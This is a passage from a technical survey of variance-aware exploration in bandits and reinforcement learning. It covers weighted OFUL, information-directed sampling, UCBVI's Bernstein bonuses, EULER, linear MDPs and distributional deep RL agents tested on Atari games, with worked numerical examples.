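| OFUL | d√T | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| Weighted OFUL | d√Λ + √(dT) | 416 | Yes | Yes |
| VOFUL | d^4.5 √Λ + d⁵ | 416,000 | No | No |
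| VOFUL2 | d^1.5 √Λ + d² | 416 | No | No |
| Weighted OFUL+ | d√Λ + d | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| SAVE | d√Λ + d | 110 | No | Yes |

If the noise disappeared, the bound would stay at 1,000 for OFUL but fall to 316 for Weighted OFUL and to 10 for the last two rules. Regret of order d is unavoidable because the learner needs about d trials to determine d unknown numbers, even when every reward is exact.

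These figures show how the bounds grow, but they do not predict the actual regret. The bound for Weighted OFUL+ in this example is about 2.2 million, using its published constants, a 1% failure probability and vectors of length at most 1. Mean rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the regret cannot exceed 20,000. To get good results at this horizon, a designer would have to use a much smaller radius than the one in the proof. The bounds compare variance-aware rules with a count-based one and do not cover the greedy rule, which can do well when contexts vary enough.

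### When a worse action is worth choosing

Weighting makes better use of the data the learner has, but an optimistic learner still ignores noise when choosing which data to collect. Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, show this by giving every action a noisier copy with the same mean. An action and its copy have the same features, so they have the same estimate, the same w(a) and the same upper confidence bound. Thompson sampling cannot distinguish them either, because any θ it draws gives both the same mean.

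If the learner broke ties at random, it would still choose the quiet copy half the time and lose only about half of the available information. But if each noisy copy's average reward were known to be 0.001 higher, an optimistic learner would always choose the noisy copy. With variances of 1 and 0.01, it would then gather information 100 times more slowly than if it always chose the quiet one.

For separate arms, UCB-V gives a noisy arm a larger bonus because only pulls of that arm can resolve the uncertainty about it. When actions share features, trying a less noisy action may resolve that uncertainty in fewer pulls, even if that action cannot be the best.

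Suppose a learner knows that a familiar action has a mean reward of 0.55. A new action has an estimated mean of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.1, and its rewards have a variance of 1. A test version of the new action depends on the same unknown feature, but its mean reward is always 0.2 lower and its reward variance is only 0.01. The table uses confidence bounds of two standard errors. An action's largest plausible loss is the highest upper bound among all actions, 0.70, minus that action's lower bound.

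| Action | Estimate | Upper bound | Largest plausible loss | Information gain | Loss² / information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 | Infinite |
| New | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.010 | 16 |
| Test version | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.52 |

An optimistic learner picks the new action. If its estimate stays at 0.50, the upper bound falls to 0.55 after 1,500 pulls, which lose 0.05 of reward each, or 75 in total. Fifteen pulls of the test version would provide the same information and lose 0.25 each, or less than 4 in total.

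Information-directed sampling makes this trade explicitly. In Kirschner and Krause's version, the information gain from an action is ln(1 + w(a)²/ρ(a)²), where ρ(a)² is the variance of its noise (or, for noise that is not Gaussian, a similar bound). The learner chooses a probability distribution over actions that minimizes

(expected largest plausible loss)² / expected information gain.

In the example, the best distribution picks the test version with probability 1/3 and the familiar action with probability 2/3, which gives a ratio of 0.39. Randomizing helps because the familiar action has low regret but gives the learner no information, while the test version is informative but has high regret. Kirschner and Krause prove that the learner never needs to mix more than two actions. A simpler variant picks the single action with the lowest ratio and takes no more computation than an upper confidence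 bound.

The ratio appears in the objective because it controls regret. The loss in each round is the square root of the product of the ratio and the information gain. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, total regret is at most the square root of the product of the summed ratios and the total information gain, and in a linear bandit the total information gain is only of order d ln T. With equal noise, this bound matches the usual one for optimistic rules. In the example with copies, it depends only on the noise of the quiet versions. Kirschner and Krause did not obtain a bound that adapts to noise patterns in general, and they assumed that the learner knows how noisy each action is.

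Their experiments separate the benefit of weighting from that of choosing informative actions. They used 30 random actions with three features each and noise levels from 0.1 to 1, with results averaged over 500 runs. The baselines were two versions each of UCB and Thompson sampling. One version assumed the highest noise level for every action, and the other used weighted regression to account for differences in variance. Information-directed sampling had lower regret than both versions of UCB when its information gain counted only what an action would reveal about the current UCB choice. A similar variant built around the Thompson sampling choice had lower regret than both versions of Thompson sampling, but it has no regret guarantee.

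With equal noise, the variant built around the UCB choice did about as well as ordinary UCB. The randomized rule using the general formula for information gain explored too much, because the formula also rewarded information about clearly poor actions. The benefit therefore depends on which information the rule rewards.

### Variance-aware Thompson sampling

A Thompson sampling learner can use the same weights in its posterior. An earlier method for linear bandits, LinVDTS, does this without knowing the variances. Its regret bound is d^1.5 √Λ + d^1.5, which is worse than the bounds for the best optimistic rules by a factor of √d. Ordinary Thompson sampling has the same weakness when noise is equal. Tong Zhang showed in 2022 that it can be suboptimal in the worst case and proposed feel-good Thompson sampling, which makes the random draws more optimistic to fix this.

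Li and Gu (2025), in *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, combine this remedy with variance weights. Their learner draws a whole reward function f, which need not be linear. After t − 1 rounds, the probability of drawing f is proportional to its prior probability times

exp( −Σ (rₛ − f(xₛ, aₛ))²/σₛ² + λₜ · maxₐ f(xₜ, a) ),

where xₛ is the context in round s, and a tiny floor keeps the variances above zero. The sum favors functions that fit the past data, especially the precise observations. The last term favors functions that promise a high reward in the current context.

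The strength of this optimism, λₜ, is proportional to √Λₜ/σₜ², where Λₜ is the sum of the variances so far. The learner therefore explores more when feedback will be precise, and otherwise relies more on its existing estimates. For example, a round with variance 0.01 gets about 100 times as much optimism as one with variance 1.

For linear rewards, Li and Gu prove a regret bound of order d√Λ + d, which matches the bounds for Weighted OFUL+ and SAVE. For a finite class of F possible reward functions, their bound is of order √(D · ln F · (1 + Λ)) + D. D measures how badly a function that fits the past actions can still mispredict new ones, and it is about d for linear functions.

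The learner must know the variance before it chooses an action, whereas Weighted OFUL can receive it together with the reward. The variance therefore cannot depend on the chosen action, which excludes Kirschner and Krause's noisy copies. Sampling from the posterior is also harder than in ordinary linear Thompson sampling with a Gaussian prior, because the maximum over actions makes the posterior non-Gaussian.

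### When total variance is the right measure

If the available actions can change in every round, no rule can improve much on d√Λ. *Variance-Dependent Regret Lower Bounds for Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves a lower bound of order d√Λ / ln T for this case. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Total Variance Barrier*, point out that the bound holds even if the learner knows every variance in advance. An opponent who controls the available actions can offer only uninformative ones whenever the noise is low, so the learner cannot take advantage of those rounds.

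The bound can be lower when there are few actions. According to Zhao, Jin and colleagues, the VarCB algorithm of Jia and colleagues (2024) has regret of order √(KdΛ) + d² with K actions. For K = 2 and d = 100, the factor multiplying √Λ is 14, compared with 100 for SAVE. But d² is 10,000, so the VarCB bound is smaller only once Λ exceeds about 13,000. With a variance of 0.25 per round, Λ reaches that level after about 53,000 rounds. Jia and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order √(min(K, d)Λ) + d when d is at most √(KT).

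They also studied general reward functions and, as Li and Gu explain, distinguished noise that the learner's action can affect from noise that it cannot. When the action can affect the noise, their bound has the form D√Λ + D, where D is now the eluder dimension. This is roughly the largest number of actions in a row whose rewards a learner can predict wrongly even though its predictions fit all earlier actions.

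With a fixed set of actions, the total variance can be a poor guide to difficulty. If half of the rounds became noise-free, Λ would only halve, although about d noise-free trials in different directions are enough to determine θ. Zhao, Jin and colleagues study simple regret, which is the gap between the best action and the one the learner recommends after T rounds of exploration. They obtain a bound of order

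d / √(Σ 1/σₜ²),

where the sum leaves out roughly the d quietest rounds. The correction is necessary because a single noise-free round would make the full sum infinite but reveal θ in only one direction. A lower bound with the full sum nearly matches this result.

Apart from that correction, the bound equals d√(H/T), where H is the harmonic mean of the variances, which depends mostly on the smallest values. If half the rounds have a variance of 0.01 and half have a variance of 1, the ordinary mean is 0.505 and the harmonic mean is about 0.02. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound on simple regret is 0.014, compared with 0.071 if the ordinary mean is used in place of H. The ordinary mean is about 25 times the harmonic mean, the same ratio as between the plain and weighted variances for the pair of measurements above.

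To reach this rate, the learner chooses the action with the largest w(a) among those that could still be best, rather than the one with the highest upper bound. For example, let θ be (1, 0) and the actions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.1). The best action is (1, 0), and (0.9, 0.1) is nearly as good. An optimistic learner soon concentrates on these two, but a trial of (0, 1) gives 100 times as much information about the second feature as a trial of (0.9, 0.1). If a low-noise period begins while (0, 1) could still be best, the new rule uses that period to try (0, 1) and measure the second feature directly.

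Each trial of (0, 1) gives up a full unit of reward. This loss adds to ordinary regret but not to simple regret, which measures only the quality of the final recommendation. Zhao, Jin and colleagues therefore warn that a better rate for simple regret need not carry over to ordinary regret. They bound ordinary regret by adding up the simple-regret bounds for all rounds, and the result depends on when the low-noise rounds occur.

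Over a million rounds, half with a variance of 0.01 and half with a variance of 1, the sum is about 210d before constants and logarithms if the low-variance half comes first and 1,540d if it comes last, while d√Λ is about 710d in either order. Precise data help more early on, when the learner still has many decisions to make. The method also requires the environment to report the variance after every round, and Zhao, Jin and colleagues leave the case of unknown variances open.

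## Decisions over many steps and the variance of future value

In a Markov decision process, both the rewards and the next state are random. The learner can again explore by counting trials or by measuring variance, but the main source of variance is now the value of the next state.

### The mean value of the next state

There are S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each, so the learner takes T = KH steps in total. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. To keep the formulas short, we assume that the learner knows the rewards and doesn't know only the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a.

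The value function Vₕ(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode for someone who starts in state s and acts optimally. The value of taking action a first is

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. After the last step the value is zero, so one can compute all the values by working backwards. Regret adds up, over the episodes, the difference between the optimal value of the starting state and the value of the policy the learner followed.

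The unknown part of this formula is the mean of Vₕ₊₁ over the next states. Each trial of an action leads to one next state s′ and gives one sample, Vₕ₊₁(s′). If the learner knew Vₕ₊₁, estimating this mean would be like estimating the mean of a bandit arm with rewards between 0 and H. The best earlier regret bound relied on confidence sets for the S transition probabilities. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) removed a factor of √S from that bound by using a confidence interval for the mean, which is a single number.

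Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), does the following in each episode:

1. It computes how often each next state has followed each action.
2. It works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it adds up the reward, the average estimated value of the next states and a bonus, and caps the sum at its level from the previous episode. The highest sum in a state becomes that state's estimated value.
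3. It runs the episode, always choosing the action with the highest sum.

A bonus at a late step also raises the estimated value of earlier actions that lead there, so the learner will pass through familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one. Epsilon-greedy, a mean-only rule, does not plan exploration this way. If the only reward lies at the end of a chain, and reaching it takes the right choice between two actions 20 times in a row, random choices succeed in about one episode in a million.

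### A bonus from the range or from the variance

UCBVI has a count-based version and a variance-aware version. The count-based bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality and uses only the fact that values lie between 0 and H. The variance-aware bonus comes from Bernstein's inequality. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, reduced the constants in both. For an action with n trials, their bonuses are

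- Hoeffding: 2HL / √n
- Bernstein: √(4LV / n) + 7HL / (3(n − 1)) + √(4C / n),

where L = ln(5HSAT/δ), δ is the allowed probability of failure, and V is the variance of the estimated values over the next states seen so far.

The first two parts of the Bernstein bonus have the same form as the UCB-V bonus. The third part is necessary because the learner measures the variance of its own optimistic estimates, not of the true values. At the start, every next state has the same maximal estimate, so V is zero even if the true values differ widely. The correction C is the average over next states of

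min{ 84²H³S²AL² / N(s′), H² },

where N(s′) is the number of episodes that have reached s′ at the following step.

Suppose H = 10, S = 5, A = 2, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, so L is about 23. Suppose also that an action has been tried 10,000 times and has led equally often to a state worth 4 and a state worth 5, which gives a variance of 0.25. The Hoeffding bonus is 4.6, nearly half the range of possible values. The Bernstein bonus is 0.30, the sum of its three parts, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20.

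The third part is the largest because C is still at its cap of H². C would start to fall only after about 1.9 billion visits to each next state. Until then, the third part equals 2H/√n, which depends only on the count n and is smaller than the Hoeffding bonus by a factor of L.

### Adding up the variances in an episode

The Bernstein bonus improves the regret bound because the values of successive states cannot all be highly uncertain in the same episode. Let G be the total reward in an episode under a fixed policy, and let V now denote that policy's own value function. Each move to a new state changes the expected total by

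Dₕ = Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − (mean of Vₕ₊₁ over the possible next states).

These changes add up to G − V₁(s₁), the difference between the actual total and the total expected at the start. Each change has mean zero given everything before it, so changes at different steps are uncorrelated. The variance of G is therefore the expected sum of the next-state variances over the episode. This is the law of total variance, applied once per step. Since G lies between 0 and H, its variance is at most H²/4.

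If the first move of a 100-step episode leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that gives no reward, the variance of future value is about 2,450 at that move and zero at every later one. If every move instead leads to a fresh coin toss for a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is 0.25 at each move and about 25 in total. A bound that allowed a variance of H²/4 at every step would give a total of 250,000.

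The leading part of regret is the sum of √(L · variance / n) over all steps. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√L · √(sum of the variances) · √(sum of 1/n).

The sum of 1/n is at most of order SA ln T, because each state-action pair contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … . The variances sum to at most order H² per episode, or HT over all T steps, so regret is of order √(HSAT), up to logarithmic factors. With the Hoeffding bonus, every step counts as if its variance were of order H², so the total is H²T. The regret bound is then H√(SAT), which is larger by a factor of √H, or ten for 100-step episodes.

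Azar and colleagues completed the argument by showing that the variances of the estimated values stay close enough to those of the policy being followed. Their rate matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors once T is at least about H³S³A. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the Bernstein bonus also removes a factor of √H and reaches the lower bound when the transition probabilities can differ from step to step.

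With H = 10, S = 5 and A = 2, the tightened bound of Drago and colleagues becomes informative only after about 11 billion steps. Before then, it is larger than T, the most that any learner could lose.

### Tests with three to five states

Drago and colleagues compared the bonuses on randomly generated problems with three states, three actions and episodes of 5 or 10 steps. They averaged results over 10 runs of up to a million episodes. UCBVI had far lower regret with either the original or the tightened Bernstein bonus than with the original Hoeffding bonus of 7HL/√n.

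This is weak evidence that measuring variance helps. A learner can reach a state at a given step at most once per episode, so N(s′) never exceeded a million, while C would have dropped below its cap only after more than 300 million visits. If the experiments used the bonuses as published, the third part of the Bernstein bonus depended only on visit counts throughout, and the original Hoeffding bonus was around 50 times as large as that part. As with UCB1-Tuned and UCB1, much of the advantage may come from a smaller multiplier. Testing a Hoeffding version with a bonus of 2H/√n would have settled the question.

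The proven bounds do not explain the result either. For five-step episodes, the leading term is 24eL√(HSAT) with the tightened Bernstein bonus and about 22eL√(HSAT) with the tightened Hoeffding bonus, and the remaining terms are also smaller with the Hoeffding bonus.

A second test used RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem in which a swimmer must go against a current to reach the best reward, with five states and 10 steps. The tightened Bernstein bonus, whose leading terms were smaller by a factor of √2, reduced regret by a factor of 1.87. This is close to the factor of 2 expected if the number of exploratory trials grows as the square of the bonus, as it does in a bandit with a fixed gap.

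Both tests included MVP (monotonic value propagation), a variance-aware method that revises its estimates for an action only when the number of trials has doubled. Its regret has the optimal order at every horizon, so in theory it avoids UCBVI's long initial period, but its constants are much larger. On the random problems, its regret began to level off only in the million-episode runs, and on RiverSwim it did not level off at all.

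### When regret nearly stops growing

The rate √(HSAT) covers the worst case. Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, asked how much lower regret can be on easier problems. Write W for the largest variance that any action has at any step, counting both its immediate reward and the optimal value of the next state. Their variance-aware algorithm, EULER, has regret of order

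√(W · SAT),

plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T. The learner does not need to know W.

EULER computes an upper and a lower estimate of every state's value. Its correction for using estimated values depends on the distance between the two, weighted by how often each next state has occurred. The correction therefore shrinks as the two estimates get closer for the most frequent next states, whereas UCBVI's correction follows a worst-case formula.

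In a deterministic environment W is zero, so the √T term disappears. The remaining bonus for an action falls as H/n instead of H/√n, so regret grows only logarithmically. Over 10,000 trials, the sum of 1/n is about 10, while the sum of 1/√n is about 200. Zanette and Brunskill prove a bound of order SAH² for this case, up to logarithms. An algorithm designed for deterministic environments could try every transition once and lose at most about SAH. EULER isn't given that information, so it has to keep retrying actions, much as UCB-V does with an arm that has always given the same reward.

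Other kinds of problem also have a small W:

- States may differ greatly in value across the whole environment while each action leads only to states of similar value, as in a maze where every move goes to a neighboring square. Some earlier methods needed the range of values as an input and could fail if the designer set it too low.
- If the learner's actions do not affect the next state, the problem is really a contextual bandit. EULER's leading term is then √(SAT), the best possible rate for such a bandit with a table of contexts, even though the learner was not told that its actions have no later effects.
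- On the chain that defeats epsilon-greedy, the bound is lower than the worst-case one by a factor equal to the length of the chain, once K is large.

Zanette and Brunskill also cite earlier measurements of W on standard test problems, including ones about a taxi, an inventory and a car that must climb a hill. W was often far below the worst case, and it correlated with how hard the problems were to learn. These measurements did not test EULER.

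A second bound applies when the total reward in an episode cannot exceed some limit G. EULER's leading term is then at most of order G√(SAK), and again the algorithm does not need to be given G. In a game that pays 1 for a win and nothing otherwise, this term is the same for 1,000 moves as for 10, although the smaller terms still grow with H.

W can be misleading because it is a maximum. One gamble with a variance of 2,000 sets W to 2,000, even if a good policy never takes that gamble. Zhao, Jin and colleagues describe a successor, MVP-V, whose regret grows instead with the square root of the total variance of the value function. MVP-V also keeps the optimal worst-case rate.

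### Learning the whole distribution of returns

A learner can also use distributional reinforcement learning to get variance-dependent guarantees without computing a variance. It estimates the full probability distribution of the return (the total reward still to come) rather than only its mean.

Suppose the learner has F candidate distributions, one of them correct, and picks the one under which the n returns so far are most likely. The squared Hellinger distance between two densities p and q is half the integral of (√p − √q)², and between the chosen distribution and the true one it is typically at most of order (ln F)/n. If two distributions on the range from 0 to H have Hellinger distance D, and one of them has standard deviation σ, their means differ by at most order σD + HD². The error in the estimated mean is therefore at most of order

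σ√(ln F / n) + H ln F / n,

which has the same two parts as an empirical Bernstein bound.

The variance enters through the likelihood. For Gaussian returns, a candidate whose mean is wrong by 0.1 loses 0.5 in log-likelihood per observation when σ is 0.1, but only 0.005 when σ is 1. The more precise observations therefore count 100 times as much, as in weighted least squares.

Adding up such errors over the steps again gives a bound whose leading term grows with the square root of the variance, called a second-order bound. A first-order bound depends instead on the size of the expected total reward. The distributional approach requires the strong assumption that the candidates include the right distribution of returns at every step, not only the right mean. Neural networks can satisfy this only approximately.

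### Gaps and variance together

In a many-step problem, the gap Δ of an action is the difference between its value and that of the best action in the same state, assuming optimal behavior afterwards. *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, 2026) combines this gap with the variance in a bound for UCB-Bernstein+. The algorithm is model-free, meaning it stores estimated values but no table of transition probabilities. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 values per step, while the table would have 10 million entries.

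UCB-Bernstein+ uses the smaller of a variance-based and a count-based bonus, as UCB-min does for bandits. It updates an action's value only at the end of a stage, and each stage is about 1 + 1/H times as long as the last. The number of policy changes therefore grows only logarithmically with K, which matters when changing the policy takes substantial resources, as in hardware placement.

Each suboptimal action at step h contributes about

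(Wₕ + β²) · H³ ln(SAT) / Δ

to the regret bound, where Wₕ is the largest next-state variance at that step. A similar term covers the optimal actions. The number β is a tolerance that appears only in the proof. Lowering it reduces these terms but raises a further one, H⁶SA(ln SAT)²/β. In a deterministic problem, the best choice of β gives a bound proportional to 1/Δ^(1/3), where Δ is now the smallest gap. Making the gap 1,000 times smaller raises this bound tenfold, while the count-based bounds that Zhang and colleagues compare it with would rise a thousandfold.

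The dependence on H is still poor. For 10-step episodes, the H^(16/3) in the deterministic bound is about 215,000, whereas the H² in EULER's SAH² is 100, and EULER's term does not depend on the gap. EULER stores a transition table and assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, but the two bounds differ by far more than those differences in setting would suggest. In the worst case, UCB-Bernstein+ also remains a factor of √H above the lower bound.

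Zhang and colleagues tested UCB-Bernstein+ on random problems of four sizes, the largest with 15 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and two million episodes. It had lower regret than the count-based UCB-Hoeffding and two earlier variance-aware algorithms. All four used the same coefficient, √2, in the leading part of the bonus, so this comparison is a better test of the effect of measuring variance than the UCBVI comparison. It does not isolate that effect completely, because the stage-wise updates also differ.

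The test problems were also easy to explore. Zhang and colleagues drew the transition probabilities at random over all the states, so nearly any action could lead to any state and no reward required a long sequence of correct choices. For each size they generated one problem and ran it 10 times, which measures how results vary between runs but not how the ranking changes between problems.

### Linear processes and the K^(1/4) term

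A table of values is impractical when there are more states than the learner can visit. In a linear Markov decision process, each state-action pair has a known vector φ(s, a) of d features, and the reward and the probability of each next state are linear in these features. The mean of any function of the next state is then also linear in φ. The learner can therefore use regression to estimate the mean of the next state's value and the mean of its square, then subtract the square of the first estimate from the second to estimate the variance.

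*Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) introduces VA-LSVI-UCB++, a variance-aware algorithm that weights past observations by the inverse of their estimated variance. Let U be the total variance of next-state values along the learner's path. One can compute U from the optimal values or from those of the policies the learner followed, and the bound uses whichever is smaller. Up to logarithms, regret is of order

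d√(HU) + d⁵H⁴.

In the worst case, the first term is d√(H³K), which matches the lower bound. In a deterministic process it vanishes.

The regret bounds of two earlier variance-aware algorithms, VARA and HEAVY-LSVI-UCB, have an additional term of d^3.5 · H^2.75 · K^(1/4), even in deterministic processes. This term comes from the floor that both algorithms set under the standard deviation to limit the weight of any one observation. A floor of size f adds about f√K to the regret bound, but the confidence radius in their proofs grows as 1/f. The best choice is f of order K^(−1/4), which makes both contributions of order K^(1/4).

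The new proof splits each regression target into a part that depends only on the fixed optimal values and a remainder that shrinks as the estimates improve. The radius then depends only logarithmically on the floor, so the squared floor can be as low as H²/K, which adds just H³ to the total estimated variance over all episodes. The researchers brainstormed the proof ideas with Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, then simplified and checked the proofs.

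Removing the K^(1/4) term matters only when the number of episodes, K, is very large. With d = 10 and H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the constant term d⁵H⁴ is a billion, and the old term exceeds it only after 100 billion episodes. A learner can lose at most 10 per episode, so even the new bound is uninformative for the first 100 million episodes. The new bound is still a large improvement on that of LSVI-UCB++, the algorithm this one builds on, where the constant term d⁷H⁸ would be 10¹⁵.

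*Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* reports no experiments in its main text, and neither do the original papers on UCBVI and EULER. The largest problems in the main experiments on the other methods are those of Zhang and colleagues, which have 15 states, so the direct evidence for these bonuses comes from very small environments.

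## Deep reinforcement learning and the separation of noise from ignorance

An agent that plays a video game from the screen almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly all its trial counts would stay at zero or one. It also has no table of next states from which to compute the variance of future value. A neural network that takes the screen as input can estimate the value of each action even for screens it has never seen, but it does not indicate how reliable each estimate is. DQN (deep Q-network), the standard design, therefore explores with epsilon-greedy, a mean-only rule. Many of the comparisons below use an agent of this kind as the baseline.

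### Substitutes for a trial count

Bootstrapped DQN, which Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, produces several estimates of each action's value. Each estimate comes from a separate output, called a head, of a network with shared lower layers. The heads start from different random weights, and their estimates tend to be similar in familiar states and different in unfamiliar ones. The agent explores by picking a head at random and following its estimates, which approximates Thompson sampling.

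The name comes from a statistical method that recomputes an estimate on many resampled copies of the data. For an average of n rewards with measured standard deviation S, the spread across copies is about S/√n, the standard error. But Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018) explain in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Osband and colleagues trained all heads on the same data and relied on different starting weights and learning targets to keep their estimates different. If the heads were plain averages in a table, they would agree exactly after the first reward, however noisy it was. Disagreement between heads is therefore a rough sign of unfamiliarity and need not match the standard error.

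Heads can also give similar estimates where they have no data. A random prior counters this by adding a different fixed random function g to each head. Training cannot change g, so the trainable part of each head learns to offset it where there are data. Elsewhere some of g remains, so the heads' estimates still differ.

The uncertainty Bellman equation, from Brendan O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), carries uncertainty back from later steps to earlier ones. If u(s, a) is the variance of the estimated value of action a in state s, the equation has the form

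u(s, a) = local uncertainty + γ² · (average u at the next step),

where γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a local uncertainty of 1 ten steps ahead adds 0.82 to the variance of the action that leads there. The variance of the discounted return obeys an equation of the same form, but its local term is noise.

Other networks learn the whole distribution of the return. C51 estimates the probability of each of 51 fixed returns. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which estimates quantiles, the values below which given fractions of returns fall. Both choose actions by the mean of the distribution and explore with epsilon-greedy.

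### A bonus that never shrinks

An agent that learns a return distribution can use its spread as an exploration bonus, but the spread includes noise that more data does not remove. Suppose action A has a mean return of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while action B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. One agent adds the standard deviation of the return to each mean. A second agent adds twice the disagreement among the heads of an ensemble, which learn from resampled data so that their disagreement matches the standard error of the estimated mean. The table covers the case where every estimated mean is correct.

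| Trials of each action | Disagreement, A and B | Scores with return spread, A and B | Scores with disagreement, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 and 1.0 | 1.10 and 2.50 | 1.10 and 2.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 and 0.2 | 1.10 and 2.50 | 1.02 and 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 and 0.02 | 1.10 and 2.50 | 1.00 and 0.54 |

After four trials, the two agents have identical scores and both choose B. The second agent switches permanently to A after about 64 trials of B, having lost about 32 in total. The first agent never switches and loses 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

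Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a ten-armed bandit in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019). Rewards had a standard deviation of 1 for the best arm and 5 for the others, and a learner given a bonus based on estimated spread kept choosing the noisier arms. The same bonus can work in a deterministic environment, because the learned distribution starts wide and narrows to a single point, so its spread reflects only ignorance. A test in a nearly deterministic game may therefore miss the problem.

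Bonuses based on prediction error have the same flaw. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that they can keep rewarding an agent for visiting a well-understood state whose outcome is random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching a screen of random images.

An ensemble of return distributions can separate noise from ignorance. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, describe a method from earlier work that splits the total variance across heads and quantiles into two parts:

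- noise: average each quantile over the heads, then take the variance of these averages
- ignorance: take the variance of each quantile across the heads, then average over the quantiles.

Suppose one head estimates an action's two quantiles as −2 and 4, and another estimates them as −2 and 2. The averaged quantiles are −2 and 3, and their variance, 6.25, is the noise part. The lower quantile is the same in both heads and the upper one has a variance of 1 across them, so the ignorance part is the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5. Together the parts equal the total variance, 6.75. The heads' means, 1 and 0, have a variance of only 0.25, because the ignorance part also includes disagreement about the shape of the distribution. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used a modified version of this split to choose which past experiences a network should replay, and it beat the usual methods on 57 Atari games.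 Their agent still chose actions by epsilon-greedy.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies the distinction to choosing actions in a power grid. The controller lists feasible actions, estimates a return distribution for each, and picks the action with the highest sum of mean return and a bonus for ignorance, whose weight falls during training. The sum excludes the spread of the returns.

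### From training an ensemble to choosing an action

Nikolov and colleagues adapted information-directed sampling, which Kirschner and Krause had studied in bandits with unequal noise. Their agent, C51-IDS, combines ten Bootstrapped DQN heads with one C51 output for the return distribution. It works as follows:

1. The agent stores each state, action, reward and next state, and draws past experiences at random for training.
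2. Each head moves its estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A slowly updated copy of the same head supplies that value.
3. The C51 output learns the return distribution from the same experiences, but its errors do not change the shared layers.
4. In a new state, the agent computes each action's mean μ and standard deviation σ across the ten heads.
5. It calculates each action's largest plausible loss: the highest μ + λσ among all actions, minus the action's own μ − λσ.
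6. It divides the variance of each action's return by the average over all actions, giving ρ². Values below 0.25 count as 0.25.
7. It computes the information gain, ln(1 + σ²/ρ²), plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.
8. It takes the action with the lowest ratio of squared loss to information gain.

With λ = 2 and the disagreements from the table, the ratios after four trials are about 257 for A and 39 for B, so the agent explores B. After 100 trials the ratios are 4 and 43, so it chooses A. As in the bandit version, it would prefer a less noisy copy of B to B. Nikolov and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in their experiments, and with that value the agent would choose A even after four trials.

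The return variance in step 6 can overstate how noisy the learning signal is. Suppose an action always leads to the same next state, and a large random reward follows many steps later. The return is very noisy, but the target in step 2 becomes stable once the agent has learned the next state's value. By relying on the return variance, the agent would undervalue the information from that action.

### Scores on Atari games

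These methods are usually tested on Atari 2600 games. Nikolov and colleagues trained agents on 55 of them for 200 million frames each. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is a human player's score. DQN-IDS is a version of their agent that assumes equal noise for all actions.

| Agent | How it explores | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Epsilon-greedy | 232% | 79% |
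| Bootstrapped DQN | Randomly chosen head | 553% | 139% |
| DQN-IDS | Information-directed, equal noise | 757% | 187% |
| C51 | Epsilon-greedy | 721% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | Epsilon-greedy | 888% | 193% |
| IQN | Risk-sensitive use of learned returns | 1,048% | 218% |
| C51-IDS | Information-directed, learned noise | 1,058% | 253% |

C51 scores three times as high as DQN on average, although both explore with epsilon-greedy. Learning the return distribution evidently improves the network, so an agent that learns distributions and beats DQN has not necessarily explored better. To avoid this confound, Nikolov and colleagues did not let the C51 output train the shared layers. The rise from 757% for DQN-IDS to 1,058% for C51-IDS is therefore good evidence that accounting for noise improved exploration. The rise from Bootstrapped DQN to DQN-IDS is harder to interpret because they also changed the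 optimizer.

These scores overstate every agent's performance because Nikolov and colleagues evaluated each agent after every million frames and reported its best result. This particularly favors agents whose performance fluctuates. The means also depend heavily on a few games with enormous scores. During evaluation, the two IDS agents took the action with the highest average across heads, so their uncertainty estimates were used only for collecting data.

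Mavrin and colleagues dealt with noise by shrinking the bonus over time. Their agent, DLTV, adds

c√(ln t / t) · S₊

to each action's mean, where S₊ measures the spread of the upper half of the learned return distribution. They used only the upper half because the learned distributions were often lopsided, and high possible returns are the reason for optimism.

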